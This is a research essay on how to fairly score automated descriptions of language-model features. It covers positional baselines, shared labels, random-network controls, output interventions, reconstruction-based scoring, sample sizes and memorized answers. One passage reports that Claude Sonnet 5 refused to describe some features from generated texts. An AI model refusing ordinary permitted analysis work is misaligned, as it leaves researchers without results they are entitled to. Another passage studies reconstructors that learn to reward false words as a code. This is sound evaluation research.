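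On the stored excerpts, Jev had scored 0.478 for the same features. Those excerpts are shorter and include a larger share of active text, so the position of the peak may explain only part of the difference. The features ranked similarly on both sets (rank correlation 0.73), and Chen's planned test did not show that the giveaway changes which features score best.

Chen concludes that every score should appear next to the best score that a rule can get without the description. For a counterintuitive case, this is necessary but not enough, because the expected reading, "verbs for preparing food", would easily beat both a description taken from another feature and any rule about positions. The expected reading should therefore also be a baseline, and an explainer should get credit only for beating it on the same items.

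For features that track position, both the explainer and the scorer need the position in the original text where each excerpt starts. The positional baseline also has to be one rule for the whole collection. If each feature could have its own rule, the baseline for the artificial fifth-token feature could be "active on the fifth token", which is the correct description of that feature.

Anyone who recomputes activations for such windows should also put a start-of-text marker before each one. Without the marker, the first real token takes on the very large values that Delisle and Tan studied. When Chen recomputed the activations for Neuronpedia's excerpts, the median correlation with the stored values was 0.978 with the marker and 0.082 without it.

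### One description for many features

A description may also predict a feature's activity well and fit many other features equally well. The 722 expert-labeled features that McCann examined have only 235 different labels between them, and 82.1% of the features share a label with at least one other. McCann measures how far a label identifies its feature by

I = log₂ N − Σ (n/N) log₂ n

where N is the number of features, n is the number that share a given label, and the sum runs over all labels. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes 9.50 bits of information. The labels supply 6.65 on average, and the missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

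This overstates the problem somewhat, because the 101 features labeled "plural nouns" come from two models and 18 layers, and McCann accepts that some of them may do the same job in different places. But the experts' notes record differences that the label omits. For example, one feature is active in algebra, and others predict "are" and "were".

Detection scoring can't reveal such overlap, because it tests each description against one feature at a time. McCann's proposed comparison with neighboring features can. A judge model uses the description to rate pairs of texts, one specific to the feature and one specific to a neighbor. The discrimination score is the share of pairs in which the feature's own text gets the higher rating, which would be about 0.5 by chance. With eight neighbors and four pairs for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a single detection score.

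This method works well for a counterintuitive case and its matched control. "Press the red button" activates only the command feature, and "They bake bread every morning" activates only the control, which responds to verbs for preparing food. An explainer that gives both features the obvious reading, verbs for preparing food, scores 0 on the command feature and 1 on the control, however similar their top examples are.

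McCann also suggests an easier correction, dividing a description's detection score by the number of features that share it. This would not help here, because a wrong description keeps its full score if no other feature shares it, and changing "plural nouns" to "nouns in the plural" would avoid the penalty.

### Random networks with good scores

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores depend on a model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had Llama-3.1-70B describe 100 features from each SAE and score the descriptions by fuzzing.

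The trained and random versions of the largest model had similar scores in every layer tested. The gap was wider for the smaller Pythia models. In a control version where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so an SAE can find features that respond to a single word. A description such as "the word *stop*" may be entirely correct for such a feature. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, while features in the random ones stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

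Their result is therefore poor evidence that the tests reward false descriptions, but it does show that a high average may come from features that are easy to describe. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* similarly notes that such scores depend on the quality of the explanations and of their evaluation, as well as on the quality of the features. Comparing explainers on the same features with the same scorer avoids most of this problem.

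### Sampling beyond the top examples

Scoring a description on every input would avoid the bias towards top examples, but it is expensive when people do the rating. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of Oikarinen's *Beyond Top Activations*, estimated that rating a whole image collection for one neuron and one description would cost about $600. They wanted the correlation between the neuron's activations and the presence of the described concept over all the images, and they used importance sampling to estimate it from a few. The probability of choosing image x is roughly

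q(x) ∝ |a(x) · c(x)|

where a is the activation and c is a cheap model's guess at whether the concept is present, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each rating then gets a weight that corrects for how likely its image was to be chosen. This needed about 30 times fewer images than uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

Raters also make mistakes, and in a trial they were wrong in about 13% of cases. At that rate, a random sample would produce about 15 false positives for every true positive if the concept were present in 1% of images. Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with the cheap model's guess, which cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five. Together, the two methods reduced the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

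Oikarinen and colleagues compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two vision models. The best, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.195 and was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. The agent MAIA had an average correlation of 0.125. They suggest that methods based on language models focus on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and that the quality of these descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron.

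This kind of sampling is efficient for estimating a correlation, but it isn't designed to find inputs on which a description fails. Suppose that a neuron is active on 1% of 50,000 images, that the description also fits 1%, and that half the images in each group belong to both. If activations are either on or off and the low-compute model's guesses are correct, about 86 of 90 sampled images would both activate the neuron and fit the description. Fewer than two would do only one of these. A test for a counterintuitive case should instead sample inputs that distinguish the obvious reading from the correct one.

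### Scoring a claim about the output

All of these tests concern what activates a feature. Oikarinen and colleagues note that descriptions of a feature's effect on the output need a different method of evaluation. Input tests can give such descriptions low scores. In one case, an expert's claim that a feature predicts words about applications scored 55% in detection, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%.

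In an output test, the scorer would receive the description, a text on which the feature is active, and a planned intervention, such as setting the feature's activation to zero. It would predict which tokens the intervention will make more or less likely. The tester would then run the intervention and compare the next-token probabilities with the prediction.

The GPT-2 neuron that suppresses years can serve as an example, with the invented numbers used earlier for "The treaty was signed in". The two descriptions make opposite predictions about setting its activation to zero:

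| Next token | "Predicts years" | "Makes years less likely" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any year | Falls | Rises | 60% → 79% |
| "June" | Rises | Falls | 10% → 5.3% |
| "Paris" | Rises | Falls | 4% → 2.1% |

The three rows are one test, because probabilities sum to one, so the others have to fall when the probability of years rises. A scorer that guessed the direction would be right half the time. If it also had to pick the affected group from six, such as years, months and cities, a guess would be right one time in twelve.

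Interventions need the usual precautions, which are to use ordinary activation values, record what replaces the activation, and compare the result with that of removing another active feature. For neurons that alter the model's confidence, the prediction should be about the output's entropy instead of particular tokens.

One baseline for this test is a rule that doesn't use the description and always predicts that removing a feature lowers the probability of the most likely next token. The rule would be right about many features that promote what comes next, so the collection has to include enough features that suppress it. McCann also points out that one description may correctly predict the effects of several related features, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that the description identifies the right one.

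Input and output scores should remain separate. Combining them would penalize a description that explains only the feature's effect on the output, and a high input score could hide a wrong claim about that effect.

### Reconstruction as a score

Natural-language autoencoders are instead scored on how closely an activation can be rebuilt from a description of it. One model, the verbalizer, describes the activation in words, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild it from that text. The description covers the language model's whole internal state at one token, not a single feature. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must contain information about it, but individual statements may still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2026, warned that nothing in the training objective forces the text to be faithful.

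Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on a public system for Qwen-2.5-7B. The score was

r = (cos − floor) / (1 − floor)

where cos is the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations, and floor is the average similarity for mismatched pairs. The explanations scored 0.84. Dingeto then had a language model change one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, for 1,517 claims, and measured how far r fell. At a threshold of 0.05, only 2.1% of the claims made a difference.

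The 2.1% is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control with a topic known to be present in the activation, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. Other edits suggest the score depends on the general meaning. The score fell only to 0.75 when Dingeto paraphrased the explanation, but to 0.04 when Dingeto hid the content words. Many of the specific facts also seem to be missing from the activation. Simple classifiers trained on it recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general topic, so the verbalizer may be filling gaps with plausible details.

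A score can also depend on a false statement. Dingeto trained small systems on made-up stories whose facts were all known. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, but the explanation placed her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, so the reconstructor was using the wrong words as a code. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same explanations, most of the false words no longer affected the score, but true ones still did. A scorer trained with an explainer may therefore learn to reward the explainer's errors, which is a good reason to train them separately.

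A tester can use the same kind of edit to check a set of scoring items before any explainer sees them. The tester takes the correct description of the year neuron, changes "less likely" to "more likely", and scores both versions. If the scores are about the same, the items can't register the error and need replacing. The edit must change nothing else. One of the two language models that Dingeto tried for making such edits got them wrong about a third of the time, mostly by rewriting too much, and this made the claims seem about seven times as important as they were.

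## How many cases a fair comparison needs

Even if every item in a collection distinguishes the right description of a feature from the expected reading, detecting a difference between two explainers still depends largely on how many items there are and how much they differ from one another.

### The margin of error on a small set

If an explainer solves a share p of n independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is

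margin = 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 50% on the 19 neuron puzzles has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, so the explainer's true success rate could be as low as 30% or as high as 70%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula for tests of language models, treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger population. The formula assumes that the average score roughly follows a bell curve, which is safe only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. It fails most obviously when scores are extreme. If an explainer solves all 19 puzzles, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the explainer were certain to solve every other puzzle too.

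The Wilson interval avoids this problem, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes it in a software library for comparing models. It gives a range of 83% to 100% for 19 out of 19, and 32% to 73% for 10 out of 19. For middling scores, it differs little from the simpler formula.

### Comparing two explainers

To plan a comparison, the tester chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and accepts some risk of error. The convention is a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of cases is then

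n = (1.96 √V₀ + 0.84 √V₁)² / δ²

An explainer scores 1 on a case if its description is correct and 0 if it is wrong. V₁ is the variance of the difference between the two explainers' scores, and V₀ is what that variance would be if the explainers were equally good.

If each explainer has its own cases and the true success rates are 50% and 70%, V₀ is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 and V₁ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.46, so each explainer needs 93 cases. Distinguishing success rates of 50% and 60% would take about 390 cases per explainer.

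If both explainers see the same cases, an easy or difficult selection affects them equally. V₀ becomes D, the share of cases on which exactly one of them is right, and V₁ becomes D − δ². If D is 30%, 57 cases are enough. If the two explainers succeed independently of each other, D is 50% and the comparison needs 96 cases, so sharing cases doesn't reduce the number needed. Miller expects scores to be correlated even across unrelated models. That may be less true here, because an explainer that reads output weights could get the suppression neurons right and miss the positional features, while one that edits texts does the reverse.

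Of 57 shared cases, one explainer would succeed where the other fails on only about 17. For so few cases, Chandrahas uses an exact form of McNemar's test, which calculates how often 17 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly. A split of 13 to 4 is just significant (p = 0.049), but 12 to 5 is not (p = 0.14). The exact test is slightly stricter than the formula, so a careful tester would collect a few more than 57 cases.

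Comparing more explainers again raises the number of cases needed. Five explainers make ten pairs, and the simplest correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate by ten, which raises the requirement from 93 cases to 159. When Chandrahas compared nine language models on an exam of 14,042 questions and corrected for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. The largest of those three was 1.3 points.

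Explainers built on language models also give different answers from one run to the next. In an example from Miller, running each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and four runs cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

### The cost of finding the cases

In the audit of 50 features, seven looked like candidates for a collection. At that rate, finding 93 cases means auditing about 660 features. The rate is uncertain, with a range of roughly 7% to 26%, so the audit might need anywhere from about 350 to 1,300 features. The true number may be near the top of this range or above it, since some of the seven may not qualify.

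Parkhamchuk and Payne spent between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature on their agent, so running it on 660 features would cost about $260 to $1,100. People's time would cost more. If checking each feature takes half an hour, the audit takes 330 hours, not counting the time of the readers who supply the expected readings.

A filter on weights or position can reduce this work, because a computer can apply it to every feature. Suppose a filter keeps 10% of all features, including half of those that qualify. The share of audited features that qualify then rises from 14% to 70%, and finding 93 cases takes about 130 audits instead of 660. The filter would have to run on about 1,300 features, but nobody would have to read the examples for the ones it rejects. These percentages are invented, and a tester would need a small pilot audit to find the real ones.

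Filters are most useful for types that are rare in a random sample. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,998 randomly drawn SAE features of Qwen3.6-27B by what their activating texts have in common. It counted 104 features that depend on punctuation position and 37 that depend on whitespace position. Even if all 37 whitespace features were counterintuitive, finding 20 such features at random would take about 1,080 audits. Many of the 37 probably aren't counterintuitive, because the pattern was visible in the texts.

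A filter also determines what kinds of cases the collection contains. Sun and colleagues used output weights to find 114 first-letter features in a single layer, more than 93. But a collection of those 114 would mostly measure whether an explainer proposes first letters as the explanation.

### Why similar cases count for less

If an explainer solves one first-letter case, it will probably solve the next, so the second result adds little information. With m cases of each type, n cases are worth about

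effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the correlation between results on two cases of the same type. It is 0 if success on one case has no bearing on the other, and 1 if the explainer always solves either all the cases of a type or none. The table assumes that ρ is 0.3.

| Collection | Cases per type | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases in 5 types | 20 | 15 |
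| 1,000 cases in 5 types | 200 | 16 |
| 100 cases in 20 types | 5 | 45 |
| 100 cases in 50 types | 2 | 77 |

Collecting ten times as many cases of the same five types would add almost nothing, because the effective number of cases can never exceed 5/0.3, or about 17. Spreading the original 100 cases over 20 types would triple the effective number. With five cases of each type, reaching an effective number of 93 would take about 205 cases in 41 types, which is probably more types than researchers have described so far.

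The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but the effect is large in real tests. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was about three times as large once Miller allowed for questions that share a passage, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model tests are 40% to 60% too small.

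This correction applies to claims about counterintuitive features in general. A tester who only wants to know which explainer is better at first-letter cases can use every such case available, but the result will hold only for that type. To make a separate claim about each of the five types, the tester needs enough cases of each.

The texts that test a single feature are related too. If the scorer applies each description to 20 discriminating texts, 93 features produce 1,860 answers but still only 93 cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* has a similar problem with several paraphrases of the same question, and handles it by resampling whole questions when it estimates the error.

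### Scoring cases together with their controls

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tested its guesses about which element mattered on pairs of texts that differed only in that element. A tester can likewise pair each counterintuitive case with its matched control, and give credit only when the explainer describes both correctly.

| Explainer | Counterintuitive cases right | Controls right | All items right | Pairs right |
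|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the obvious reading | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always rejects the obvious reading | At most 100% | 0% | At most 50% | 0% |
| Gets 80% of each right, independently | 80% | 80% | 80% | 64% |

Under this rule, always rejecting the obvious reading scores no higher than always giving it. But each pair counts as one case, so a comparison that needs 93 cases requires 186 features.

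A control has to match its test case in layer, activation frequency and activation strength, as well as in its examples. Otherwise, an explainer could use those differences to decide when to reject the obvious reading. For example, suppression neurons are concentrated near the end of a model, so if their controls came from the middle, the layer number would distinguish them. The tester should also present the two members of a pair separately, because the task is easier when exactly one of them is known to be counterintuitive.

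### Who supplies the readings and the functions

The expected readings should come from people who see only the top examples, and a few readers are not enough to show what people in general would say. If five readers all give the same description, the Wilson interval for the share of people who would give it extends down to 57%. With ten readers, it extends down to 72%.

Determining the actual functions requires a separate method, because a published explanation may be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations with published ones for six circuits. A circuit is a group of model components that carry out a task together, and most of the components in these six were attention heads. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, that head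 gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases.

Another circuit, in LLaMA-7B, tracks which object is in which box. According to its published explanation, 40 heads retrieve the correct object. Over 500 examples, how often a head attended most to that object ranged from 2% to 90%, depending on the head. An explainer that correctly described the 2% head would score lower if it were graded against the published explanation.

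The people or systems that determine each feature's function should also be independent of the explainers being compared. If a language model investigates the features and is then tested as an explainer, its mistakes will be in the answer key and will be scored as correct when it repeats them.

### Selecting cases by one explainer's failures

Collecting difficult cases by running an existing explainer and keeping those it gets wrong makes the comparison unfair to that explainer. Suppose explainers A and B each solve half of all cases, independently of each other. On the cases that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally good. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that datasets researchers had collected by trying to defeat one language model were more challenging and seemed to affect that model disproportionately.

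The way test cases are selected can also favor one explainer. Lee and colleagues also tested their five prompts on neurons that had scored above 0.35 when GPT-4 explained them with OpenAI's original prompt. With GPT-4 again as the explainer, the original prompt ranked first on these neurons, averaging 0.228 against 0.217 to 0.225 for the others, but fourth on random neurons. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but Lee and colleagues recognized that the selection was biased.

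The seven features from the audit have this problem, because the auditors found them by looking for faults in Delphi's descriptions. They are useful for estimating how common such features are, but a comparison that includes Delphi should leave them out. To keep the comparison fair, the choice of features should depend only on their expected readings and actual functions.

### Evidence, tools and a human baseline

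An explainer can fail because it reasons badly or because the evidence doesn't contain the answer. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a model to write text that strongly activates a feature, given only the feature's direction in the residual stream. They compared it with a language model that saw 16 excerpts on which the feature was active. Within eight attempts, the model that saw excerpts activated 95.3% of 492 features, and the model given only the direction activated 88.8%. The gap was widest for the rarest quarter of the features, where the rates were 84.5% and 62.4%.

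The type of feature mattered even more. The direction reader failed on 29% of features for lists and tables and the excerpt reader on 3%, but both almost always succeeded on features for topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that a direction doesn't fully determine the context in which some features are active. If so, including many layout features would lower the score of any explainer that receives only directions, however well it reasons. But the excerpt reader's success doesn't prove that the excerpts reveal a feature's function, since it can succeed by imitating them. To check that an item is solvable, a tester could show experts the evidence with both descriptions and see whether they can pick the right one.

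Access to experiments should also be equal, or the result will show only that experiments help. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent tools for changing activations and reading attention, and it made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. They also tested a one-shot system, which gave the same language model a fixed set of results from the same kinds of tools. The two did about equally well, so letting the agent design its own experiments had no clear effect on its score.

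*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a different task. Agents predicted how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior, and those with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than those that only read the transcript. A comparison of feature explainers therefore needs a version of each explainer that sees the examples but has no tools, as well as the baselines that ignore the description.

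The experts in the human baseline should have the same evidence and tools as the explainers and be graded by the same scorer. If experts who can run experiments also fail a case, the answer key or the scorer may be wrong, as the experts' low detection scores in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison suggest. The experts in the baseline can't also supply the expected readings.

### The effect of the example set

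The examples shown to an explainer can change its score as much as switching to a better explainer would. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 describe up to 512 features of Qwen3.6-27B from different sets of examples. One set held the 16 excerpts from a 10-million-token corpus that activated the feature most strongly. Another held the 16 most strongly activating texts out of 64 that their trained model had written for the feature. The same scorer then applied each description to 20 active and 20 inactive corpus excerpts.

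| Measure | Corpus excerpts | Generated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (balanced accuracy) | 0.810 | 0.680 |
| Fuzzing | 0.775 | 0.644 |
| Active excerpts accepted | 71% | 38% |
| Inactive excerpts rejected | 91% | 99% |

Both columns used the same explainer, so the 13-point difference in detection comes from the examples. Noise is too small to explain it, since repeating the scoring or using new test excerpts moved the corpus result by about one point at most. Descriptions based on the generated texts were too narrow. For a feature that is active on reports of scientific findings, nearly all the generated texts were variations on "The analysis identified dozens of known compounds". The description based on those texts scored 0.62 in detection, against 0.88 for the one based on the corpus. Choosing the most varied of the 64 texts instead of the strongest raised the average only to about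 0.69.

The comparison favors the corpus excerpts in several ways, as De Schamphelaere and colleagues partly acknowledge. The test excerpts came from a corpus too, and the explainer was given nearly twice as much text in the corpus condition. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to describe more features from generated texts, so the detection averages cover 506 features for corpus excerpts and 456 for generated texts. Counting refusals as guesses widens the gap slightly, to 0.807 against 0.660.

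For counterintuitive cases, the order might even reverse. With the invented recipe feature, for example, a generator that isn't limited to the corpus might write commands unrelated to food. Nobody has tested this, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues' generator often fails on layout features, which are among those that most need it. Until someone tests whether the order reverses, a fair comparison has to give every explainer the same examples or treat each way of choosing examples as a separate entry.

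### Explainers that already know the answer

Many of the best-documented cases are in published papers that a language model may have been trained on. Haklay and colleagues found clear evidence of this for a well-known GPT-2 Small circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They prompted Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, to describe the circuit. Without running any experiments, it listed the attention heads by layer and number and described their roles, largely in agreement with the original paper. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, also described parts of the circuit from memory.

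This was not obvious from the agent's ordinary work, because the agent never mentioned recognizing the task, most of its explanations avoided the paper's terms, and its score was far from perfect. Claude did not recognize the published work on the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, but it often guessed a procedure close to the published one. Such informed guessing is easier when there are few plausible answers.

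Haklay and colleagues tested whether the systems were using the evidence by mixing the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy changed little until more than 70% of the results were shuffled, then fell substantially. The fall shows that memory alone did not produce the explanations. The stable scores at lower levels of shuffling are harder to interpret, because the systems may have relied on memory or recovered the pattern despite the noise.

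Memory could push an explainer toward either the right or the wrong reading of a counterintuitive feature. A paper that describes the year neuron in GPT-2 contains the right answer, whereas a public database of labels may contain only the obvious reading. A tester can first give the explainer the model, layer and feature number, without examples, and ask what the feature does. A correct answer disqualifies the item for that explainer. Hiding these details in the real test makes recall harder but doesn't prevent it, since the explainer may recognize the examples.

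An explainer is less likely to rely on memory when the features are unpublished. A tester can train a new SAE, or build artificial features with new rules, and keep the answers private. For published features, the tester can pair one feature's number with another feature's examples and activations. If the explainer describes the feature with that number, it is relying on memory.
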